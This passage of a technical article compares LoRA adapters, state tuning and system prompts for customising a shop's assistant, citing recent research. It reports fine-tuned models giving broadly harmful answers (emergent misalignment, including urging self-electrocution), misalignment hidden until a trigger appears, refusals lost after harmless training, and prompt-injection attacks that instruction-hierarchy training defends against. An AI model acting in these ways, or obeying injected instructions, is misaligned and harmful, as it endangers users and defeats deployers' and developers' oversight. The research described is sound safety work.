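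After training, the layer applies the same weight change at token 5,000 as at token 5. The size of its effect depends on the current vector $x$, but doesn't shrink just because there is more text. An adapter that makes the shop's assistant more formal pushes towards formality as directly in the fortieth reply as in the first. The customer's messages also affect $x$ and everything else the model computes, so they may outweigh that push.

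State-offset tuning acts at every token too, but only in layers with a state. An adapter can also change the feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's vector separately and usually hold most of a model's weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that prompt and prefix tuning don't directly adapt these blocks, where many researchers suspect models store facts. State tuning also leaves these blocks unchanged.

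### Merging an adapter or keeping it separate

After training, the operator can compute $W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and store the result in place of $W_0$. The merged model has as many weights as the original and runs at the same speed. To switch to another behaviour, the operator can subtract the old product and add a new one. The subtraction may not restore $W_0$ exactly, because computers store weights with limited precision, so it is safer to keep a copy of $W_0$.

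Alternatively, the software can keep $A$ and $B$ as separate files and compute both parts of the sum. This takes some extra computation at every token, but one server can then apply different adapters to different customers' requests. Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 adapters, which changed only two of the four attention matrices in each layer, took up 35 megabytes each at rank 4.

### Which matrices to adapt

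Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters, and many later projects copied them. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found this to be a poor choice. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices learned less well than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although each had about 250 million trained parameters. Adapting both sets of matrices worked no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone.

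The choice of layers matters most when the adapter can cover only some of them. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) used a short calibration run to pick 12 of a model's 36 layers to adapt. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 25 per cent lower than with an adapter on 12 layers picked at random. The difference disappeared when all 36 layers were adapted, because there was no choice of layers to make.

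These results come from models without recurrent layers. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested two small hybrid models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. They trained rank-16 adapters on 2,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and measured the change in accuracy on other GSM8K problems. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Parts adapted | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
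|---|---|---|
| Attention | +10.2 | +17.2 |
| Feed-forward | +8.6 | +12.5 |
| Recurrent | −14.8 | +8.6 |
| Attention and feed-forward | −14.8 | +10.9 |
| Recurrent and feed-forward | −9.4 | +12.5 |
| All three | +7.8 | +12.1 |

Borobia and colleagues recommend adapting only the attention weights, and advise against changing the recurrent layers in striped hybrids such as Qwen3.5. They reason that changing a recurrent layer in Qwen3.5 corrupts the input to every later layer, while Falcon-H1's two branches receive the same input and don't interfere with each other. But each Falcon-H1 layer also feeds the layers above it, so a bad change would spread there too. Qwen3.5's performance also fell just as much when the adapter changed the attention and feed-forward weights and left the recurrent ones frozen. The drop appeared on problems that require a written-out solution, while multiple-choice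 scores stayed roughly normal, so the adapters may have disrupted how the model writes its answers without damaging what it knows.

The experiment is also small. Borobia and colleagues trained each adapter once, at a single learning rate, and tested it on 128 to 256 problems. In Qwen3.5, adapting attention alone beat adapting all three parts by between three and six problems. Thinking Machines Lab made a fairer comparison by tuning the learning rate separately for each choice of layers, but it didn't test hybrids. The best place for an adapter in a hybrid is still an open question.

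### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, sums up the older view of how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets, like those used for pretraining, but found no difference on the small and medium datasets normally used for fine-tuning. It trained Llama and Qwen models on instructions and reasoning examples, using ranks from 1 to 512 and trying a range of learning rates for each. High-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then slowed at a point that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of capacity.

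By a rough calculation, the kitchen shop is well below that limit. Suppose it has 2,000 sample replies of 100 tokens each. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a typical dataset holds about one bit of information per token, so the replies would hold about 200,000 bits. It also cites research in which networks stored up to two bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix could hold about 262,000 bits, and a full adapter covers hundreds of matrices. The adapter therefore has enough capacity for the replies, though this doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the intended behaviour from them.

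LoRA also needs about a third less computation per training step. For each weight in a matrix, full fine-tuning performs one multiplication to produce the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to compute the weight's adjustment. LoRA freezes these weights, so it skips the third multiplication. For an $N$-by-$N$ matrix, the total falls from $3N^2$ to $2N^2+6Nr$. With $N = 4096$ and rank $r = 16$, that is 33.9 million multiplications instead of 50.3 million.

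In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The lab explains that a reward for a right or wrong answer carries about one bit, however long the answer is. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about three million numbers, more than enough to store that information. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA, a variant that can train as few as one number.

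In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.9 per cent and ordinary LoRA 42.5. Rank-1 LoRA averaged 40.5, the same as the untrained model. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, averaged 46.6.

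Their comparison gave every method the same learning rate, though, and Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA consistently works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues' additional LoRA runs tried lower rates but no higher ones. The individual benchmark scores also suggest that LoRA barely learned at the chosen rate. A plain average of the six gives 36.6 per cent for both LoRA and the untrained model, and 38.8 for full fine-tuning. (The published averages are higher, so they must weight the benchmarks differently.)

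The learning rate accounts for much of the disagreement in this literature. Changing only the learning rate raised ordinary LoRA's average score on a set of language tasks from 55.2 to 79.7 in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that fewer than 30 per cent had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for ordinary LoRA and nine supposed improvements, including DoRA, all ten methods scored within one or two percentage points of one another. Their tests used supervised training, so DoRA may still have an advantage in reinforcement learning.

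Full fine-tuning outperforms LoRA in some controlled comparisons. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes one on recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each method. Ten of the LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines Lab recommends, but both rates were four times too high. This error lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. A team that can try several learning rates can expect LoRA to do about as well as full fine-tuning on ordinary adaptation data, but LoRA is the riskier choice for a team that can try only one.

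### Narrow training with broad effects

A change that acts on every token also affects subjects the training data never mentioned. When Borobia and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on general conversation with adapters on all its parts, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 29.7 to 14.1 per cent. With an adapter on attention alone, accuracy fell only to 25.8 per cent. Falcon-H1 improved at mathematics after the same training, whichever parts the adapter changed.

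The change can also affect how a model treats people. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity. Matched training data without the insecure code didn't have this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

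Betley and colleagues' method for measuring emergent misalignment became standard. The fine-tuned model answers eight harmless, open-ended questions many times, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues built "model organisms" of the effect, models deliberately given a fault so that other researchers could study it. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models under full fine-tuning, and that a single rank-1 adapter could also produce it. On a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, such an adapter has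 8,192 numbers and can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the layer's output. Restricting an adapter's size therefore does not prevent broad changes in behaviour.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models of this type gave misaligned answers to 168 prompts outside the subject of their training. The rate was 26.8 per cent for the model trained on medical advice, 34.5 per cent for the finance model and 27.3 per cent for the sports model.

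These results are encouraging for the shop, which wants its assistant to admit uncertainty on any subject. Emergent misalignment shows that training on narrow examples can produce a tendency that spreads across subjects, and developers rely on the same kind of spread when they deliberately train a model's character. The results are also worrying, because the shop may not notice everything the assistant learns from its examples. If the shop's old replies include confident guesses about which kettles work abroad, they somewhat resemble the incorrect-advice datasets, though nobody has shown that a few such guesses among thousands of good replies do any harm.

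How often emergent misalignment occurs depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight models and thirteen datasets, all at rank 32. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 items, and left out items on the subject of the training data. Their measure is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

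$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}} .$$

If a model behaved badly in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, $\Delta$ would be $0.4/0.8=0.5$. The average $\Delta$ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained adapters on the same prompts with good answers, which produced almost no increase in bad behaviour. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect a loss of ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

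The original eight questions did not detect some of the damage. Adapters trained on insecure code averaged zero on them across the eight models, even though $\Delta$ for discrimination was 0.18.

Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's hybrid architecture may explain its result. Their adapters changed the feed-forward blocks in all 64 layers and the attention matrices in 16, but not the recurrent weights in the other 48. However, Borobia and colleagues changed the mathematics scores of another hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by about ten points with adapters on attention or feed-forward weights alone, so freezing the recurrent weights doesn't generally stop LoRA from affecting a hybrid. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3.8's adapters were too weak to alter its general behaviour. They took smaller training steps than Borobia and colleagues' adapters, and the model's ability, coherence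 and refusals hardly changed either. Domingues and colleagues report that their adapters trained normally and were active in the tests, but the study used only one learning rate and one run per adapter.

### Undoing the damage

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested early reports suggesting that a little training on good examples quickly reverses emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using either a rank-1 or a rank-32 adapter. At first the model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and bad training could misalign the recovered model again. The model had evidently learned from the length of the answers as well as the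 quality of the advice.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested several training schedules for learning a narrow task and found none that clearly reduced the broad effects while learning the task equally well. Soligo and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, which steers training away from broad changes. Domingues and colleagues reviewed such remedies and concluded that they reduce the problem without removing it. Some only hide it, so that the model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers the behaviour.

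### Refusals lost after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even when the training data contain nothing harmful. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model may still refuse dangerous requests but give bad answers to innocent ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could be enough for attacks to succeed at a high rate, while the model became only slightly less useful in general. A few safety examples restored the refusals, so the model must have kept its ability to recognise dangerous requests and lost the link from recognition to refusal. Refusals collapsed less at first with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but LoRA protected them less as the amount of training grew.

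*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects other explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and another is that it depends on a small share of the weights. In either case, a small change could undo it. Filters for harmful training data can't prevent this, because the data contains nothing harmful.

Several remedies constrain the adapter itself. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) evaluates SafeLoRA, which uses the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training to define a set of directions associated with safety. SafeLoRA then compares each weight update in a trained adapter with its projection onto those directions, and replaces the update with the projection if the two differ too much. The operator needs both sets of model weights, which developers don't always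 release.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related method, SaLoRA, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's refusal rate was 82 per cent before fine-tuning, 95 per cent after harmless fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, and 99 per cent after the same fine-tuning with SaLoRA. Ordinary LoRA therefore caused no drop in refusals for SaLoRA to prevent. Since harmless data lowered refusals in one set of experiments and raised them in another, the shop would have to test its own adapter, including on dangerous requests unrelated to kettles.

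### Side effects of tuned states

There appear to be no direct measurements of emergent misalignment or lost refusals in models with tuned states. The nearest evidence comes from activation steering, which also leaves the weights unchanged. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering can make a model broadly misaligned, so freezing the weights doesn't rule out the effect. Steering resembles a rank-1 adapter because both push a layer's output along a single direction.

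A tuned state isn't protected by its size either, since the one for Qwen3.5-4B has about 1,500 times as many numbers as a rank-1 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Fading might limit the harm, because a starting state doesn't act on every token as steering and LoRA do. But Young found that tuned states changed most of the newly solved answers at the first character. If refusals also depend on the first few tokens of a reply, a tuned state acts where they are most vulnerable.

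The operator can restore the original model exactly by starting the next conversation from a state of zeros or by unloading a separate adapter. Neither helps a customer who has already received a harmful answer, so the side effects need measuring before deployment. An experiment could train a state and a rank-1 adapter on the same bad medical advice, then ask both models unrelated questions early and late in a conversation. If the misalignment faded only in the model with the tuned state, the same fading that makes a starting state unreliable for the shop's formal style would also limit its side effects.

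## System prompts: writing the behaviour in the context

A system prompt consists of tokens, whereas a tuned state or an adapter consists of trained numbers. The model processes the prompt's tokens with the same weights and operations as the customer's messages. If it prioritizes the shop's instructions over the customer's, that is because its developer trained it to.

### What the model receives

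Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. Before the model runs, a chat template turns this list into one sequence of tokens. For the kitchen shop, the sequence begins with a marker that opens the system turn, followed by the shop's four instructions and a marker that closes the turn. The customer's message comes next, between its own markers, and the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model produces its reply by continuing the sequence.

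Later tokens can attend to the shop's instructions, but the attention formula has no term for a token's role. If a customer writes "quote prices without tax", those tokens add the same kind of keys and values as the shop's. The model must rely on its learned weights to treat the two differently, based on the markers, the message order and the text itself.

Templates vary between models. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss families. Qwen 3.5's template accepts a system message only at the start, while Qwen 3's also accepts one later. In gpt-oss, the deployer's instructions go into a "developer" message. All three families' templates also put descriptions of any tools the model can call in the system or developer turn, so this turn may contain text that the shop didn't write.

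A system prompt normally comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues separated these features by sending the same line early or late, and either in its real role or as labelled text in a user message. Message order largely determined which instruction Qwen 3 followed, while gpt-oss usually followed the developer message when it followed either instruction. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the roles, which may explain the difference, but the two model families also use different chat formats.

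The wording of a message can also affect how a model treats it, whatever role the message has. According to Laddha and colleagues, Geng and colleagues found that phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a text's role from a model's internal activations, and they assigned injected text to whichever role it imitated.

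### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave a deployer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and websites. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools. They needed examples of instructions that fit together and of instructions that conflict:

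- **Compatible instructions.** A language model wrote requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them up. The researchers placed the parts in messages of different rank and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.
- **Conflicting instructions.** Here the correct response was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. If there was no sensible way to continue, the correct response was a refusal.

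In the shop example, a request to answer in Norwegian would be compatible with the system prompt, so the model should comply. If a customer asks about the kettle and wants an informal reply, the model should ignore the request for informality and just answer the question about the kettle.

Wallace and colleagues produced some of the correct responses by adding a temporary system message telling the model to treat any instructions in a text as data. They discarded the answers in which the model still followed the injected instruction, then trained it on the rest without the temporary message. This method, called context distillation, trains a model to act without a given prompt as it would with it.

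The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent for kinds of attack missing from the training data. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests on two tests where the requests were designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tried only describing the ranking in the system message, which was much less effective. A sentence telling the model to put system messages first is itself part of a system message, so it can help only as far as the model already follows such messages.

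By 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning for this purpose. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank four roles: system, developer, user and tool. The system role belongs to the model's provider, so the shop would write the developer message. Let $\mathcal B_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $\mathcal C_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions of role $i$. Going from the highest role to the lowest, the acceptable replies are

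$$\mathcal B_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal B_{i-1}\cap\mathcal C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets},\\ \mathcal B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the shop requires prices to include tax and a customer asks for an answer in Norwegian. Some replies satisfy both, so only those are acceptable. If the customer instead demands the pre-tax price and nothing else, no reply satisfies both, and the shop's rule stands. If the same message also asked for Norwegian, the formula, taken literally, would discard that request too. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer rule, under which the model rejects the conflicting part of a message and still helps with the rest.

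The training in *IH-Challenge* works as follows:

1. A language model writes a high-priority instruction, such as a requirement to include the word "kiwi", along with a short program that checks whether a reply complies. The researchers filter and review these tasks.
2. During training, a second language model writes a lower-priority message meant to make the first one break the instruction. It tries messages out on the current version of the model and revises them using the results.
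3. The model being trained answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and training reinforces those that comply.

The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means the model followed the wrong instruction. On 16 tests, GPT-5-Mini's average score for following the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Its replies became slightly less appealing, winning 66 per cent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71 per cent.

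A model can also score well on conflicting instructions by refusing too much. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When they left these out, resistance to conflicting instructions rose from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3 to 61.3. Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by having a language model rewrite only half of their user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. *HIPO* (2026) likewise used equal numbers of conflicting and compatible pairs.

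Other projects train on pairs of replies. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) put one text operation in the system message, such as enclosing the user's message in XML tags, and another in the user message, such as swapping upper and lower case in the system message. A program can carry out either operation, so it can produce both the right reply $y^+$ and the wrong reply $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the right reply relative to the wrong one. For a conversation $x$, the loss is

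$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}-m\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ordinary method sets the margin $m$ to zero. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use five levels of priority and make $m$ proportional to the distance between the conflicting levels. Training then demands a wider separation when a web page contradicts the provider's safety policy than when a customer contradicts the shop.

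*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned vector to each input token to show whether it came from the system, the user or other data. The model must still learn which source to follow. The paper also describes FocalLoRA, which adapts only the attention heads that respond to conflicts, so LoRA can strengthen a system prompt as well as replace one.

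Developers also publish rules about whose instructions take priority. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) summarises the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec. The provider's rules come first, including some that neither deployers nor users can override. Deployers such as the shop can add instructions within those limits, and users can adjust whatever the provider and deployer leave open. A tuned state has no role marker, and none of the training described here teaches a model how to rank its starting memory against a customer's request.

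### What a system prompt changes inside the model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how 20 short system prompts changed the activations in 17 Transformers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts were of five kinds: personas, output formats, subject areas, safety rules and minimal instructions. The models processed 100 general queries with each prompt and with none. At each layer, Usama and Chang compared the activations with the prompt, $X$, to those without it, $Y$, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

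$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each row holds one token's vector, and the calculation first subtracts each column's average. The score is 1 if the tokens' vectors keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and falls towards 0 as the arrangement changes. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average score was below 0.95.

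In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, personas changed 50.3 per cent of layers on average, formats 44.5, subject areas 26.2, safety rules 7.3 and minimal instructions 4.9. Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, because the safety prompts were slightly longer than the personas. The share of changed layers also varied by model, from 3.6 per cent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, averaged over all the prompts.

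Usama and Chang replaced the activations at the five layers that the system prompt changed most with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the amount of code in answers to ten programming questions more than doing the same at the five least changed layers. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of prompt from the difference between the activations with and without it, and its accuracy averaged 97.8 per cent. They conclude that safety prompts are reflected in models' activations but barely affect their behaviour, and that this helps explain why attackers can get around such prompts.

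The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because CKA can't detect a shift that is the same for every token. If a prompt adds one fixed vector to every row of $X$, CKA removes it by subtracting the column averages, and the score is exactly 1. Activation steering works by adding such a vector and can change behaviour substantially. Usama and Chang cite Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations, so a safety prompt could push a model strongly towards refusal with little effect on CKA. The classifier used the difference itself and could detect the shift, which would explain why it succeeded where CKA showed almost no change.

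Usama and Chang also found that telling a model it had no restrictions produced nearly the same pattern of CKA scores across layers as the safety prompts, with a correlation of 0.997. They take this to mean that both kinds of instruction use the same pathways. However, changes in opposite directions can produce the same scores.

The choice of queries matters too. A rule against helping with dangerous requests should change little when the question is harmless. Similarly, the tax rule could work perfectly and barely change the answer to a question about dishwasher salt, while the shop's formal style would affect nearly every sentence, much as a persona does.

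### How wording changes the effect

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) studied the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The prompt has 56 blocks of instructions, and Mason could remove 22 of them without breaking the assistant. Gemini translated the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and four models then answered English messages designed to test each of the 22 blocks.

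With Claude Haiku 4.5, removing any one of these blocks from the English prompt lowered the average score for following the instructions, but removing most of them from the Spanish prompt raised it. Mason attributes this to social conventions about commands that models have learned, which make the commands in a long series conflict in Spanish but work together in English. A statement such as "TodoWrite: disabled" avoids the problem because it states a fact rather than giving an order.

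To test this, Mason rewrote a block about saving code changes as a list of what was disabled and what was required. Variation between languages fell by 81 per cent, mainly because Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1. The reported $p$-value of 0.045 is the lowest the test could give, since it ranked this block against 21 unchanged ones and $1/22\approx0.045$. Rewriting three Spanish blocks in the same style also reduced apparent interference between instructions, including some that Mason hadn't rewritten.

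All these results come from one system prompt. Mason didn't have native speakers check the translations, ran each test only three times, and used only Haiku for the experiments on interference. Another possible explanation, besides the social one, is that models follow short, self-contained rules more reliably. The rewritten block differed from the original in layout as well as grammar, because it turned a conditional procedure into a flat list. When Mason sorted the 22 blocks by style, plain commands such as "Do X" were among the stable ones, and conditional procedures varied 2.9 times as much between languages. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing commands into statements without altering the layout.

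The order of instructions within a prompt also matters. Guo and colleagues described the instruction hierarchy to a monitoring model, including the rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank when the two conflict. Laddha and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their open models. When two conflicting lines shared a system message, the models followed the second only 11 to 36 per cent of the time, although the lines also had different labels. If the shop's phone line starts closing at 17:00, the shop should therefore delete the old time rather than just add a correction at the end.

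### Reading, editing and auditing

Changing the closing time in the prompt takes seconds, and the next conversation uses the new time. Anyone at the shop can also check the prompt for a wrong price rule or a missing instruction. They can't check a tuned state or an adapter this way, because no single number in either one represents the closing time.

Because changes to a system prompt take effect quickly, providers use them to deal with problems. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) recounts how OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in 2025 to quickly limit the model's excessive flattery. But a bad edit takes effect just as fast. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced hate speech, which the company blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

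Outsiders can follow xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt in July through the public record of its prompts. On 9 July xAI deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It added a similar line on 12 July, and on 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comparable history of adapter files would show when each file changed but not what behaviour the change was meant to affect.

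Most providers keep their system prompts secret, though, and many instruct their models not to reveal them. The shop can audit its own prompt but may not be able to see the provider's instructions above it.

A more serious objection is that reading a prompt doesn't show how it affects the model's behaviour. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about how reliably system prompts control behaviour. They warn of a "compliance illusion" when regulators judge a system by its instructions. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to the government demonstrate ideological neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. The December guidance on the order leaves system prompts out of its section on evaluating models. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives evaluators access to the prompt but doesn't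 require a log of later changes.

Mason's results support the objection. Haiku perfectly followed the original block about saving code when it was in English and did not follow it at all in Mandarin, while Gemini did the reverse. Someone who read both versions and found the translation accurate would have expected them to produce the same behaviour.

But the objection applies at least as strongly to trained tensors. An auditor can read the examples used to train an adapter or a state, but the insecure code on which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o gave no hint that the model would recommend violence. Whichever method the shop chooses, it has to test the assistant's replies.

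Those tests are easier to design for a system prompt, because the shop can delete the sentence about uncertainty, ask the same questions again and see what changes. Mason ran thousands of such comparisons for 69 dollars. The shop couldn't remove one requirement at a time from an adapter or a tuned state trained on all four, because neither has a separate part for each requirement.

A starting state can keep part of this advantage if the shop creates it from a written prompt. The prompt then documents what went into the state, and the shop can edit the text and save a new state. If the shop trains the state instead, the only readable record is the set of training examples.

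## Experiments that compare state tuning with LoRA

If the shop decides to train something, it has to choose between a tuned state and a LoRA adapter. Researchers have compared the two on several models, with mixed results. LoRA did better than a trained starting state on Mamba, worse on Qwen3.5-4B and equally well on Falcon-H1. The language tasks in these comparisons were classifying sentences, summarising dialogues, describing structured data, writing database queries and solving programming problems. None tested a formal register or a tendency to admit uncertainty, so they are indirect evidence for the shop.

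### On Mamba, the result depends on where the adapter goes

LoRA beat state tuning most clearly in an experiment by Galim and colleagues, who used a 130-million-parameter Mamba and seven tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the model separately for each task and, for both methods, kept the number of trained parameters below 0.5 per cent of the model's total. The untuned model averaged 41.0 across the tasks, while state tuning averaged 76.8 and LoRA 80.5. LoRA scored higher than state tuning on six tasks and the same on the seventh, classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

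The LoRA adapter in this comparison was outside the state space module, the part of a Mamba block that updates and reads the state. The block also has ordinary weight matrices, called linear projections, before and after this module. LoRA's scores are identical to those Galim and colleagues report for an adapter on the output projection alone. When they put LoRA inside the state space module, it averaged 78.3, only 1.5 points above the average for tuning the starting state.

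Kang and colleagues wanted to find the best way to adapt the state space module, so they applied every method, including LoRA, only to that module. The table gives their results on Mamba. In DART, the model writes sentences that express structured data, and in SAMSum it summarises dialogues. Scores on both are based on overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Model size | Starting state | LoRA in the module | State offset |
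|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average | 130M | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| DART, METEOR | 130M | 69.1 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | 1.4B | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Spider, accuracy | 1.4B | 51.8 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Spider, accuracy | 2.8B | 59.7 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

In every row, the offset beats LoRA, which beats the starting state. The offset's lead over LoRA is small, though. On Spider with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it is about 11 of 1,034 questions, and Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once. On DART, LoRA scores higher on a second measure, BLEU, with 50.8 against 47.0 for the offset.

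The offset also loses its lead on Spider if LoRA can go anywhere in the model. Galim and colleagues tried many positions on the same 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba:

| Position of the LoRA adapter | Trained share of the model | Spider accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output projection | 0.17% | 61.8 |
| Input projection, part feeding the state | 0.17% | 60.8 |
| Input projection, part feeding the gate | 0.17% | 46.3 |
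| All linear projections | 0.51% | 54.7 |
| State space module | 0.46% | 56.3 |
| All of these | 0.97% | 56.4 |

LoRA in its best position beats the offset by more than four points with fewer trained numbers, but in its worst position it scores below the starting state. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, an adapter on all parts reached 70.9, close to the 71.8 of full fine-tuning and well above the offset's 65.0. Picking the best position after seeing the scores biases the comparison in LoRA's favour, while confining LoRA to one module puts it at a disadvantage. But a team that trains an adapter can try several positions, so the unrestricted comparison is more relevant for the shop.

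The two papers have four authors in common and share some of their runs, so they aren't independent evidence. Their GLUE averages for the starting state differ slightly. Both papers report the best result from several passes through the training data, chosen using the same examples that supply the score. This probably makes all the methods look a little better than they are.

Galim and colleagues give a mathematical reason why adapting a projection works so well. For each token, the state space module computes what to write, what to read and how large a step to take. Three weight matrices produce these from the projected token. Stack the three into one matrix $W_S$, and let $W_{\text{in}}$ be the projection before them. The token $x$ then affects all three quantities only through $W_SW_{\text{in}}x$. Suppose the desired model has different matrices, $W_S^\star$ and $W_{\text{in}}^\star$.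 The existing model can match it without any change to $W_S$ if there is a new projection $\widehat W_{\text{in}}$ with

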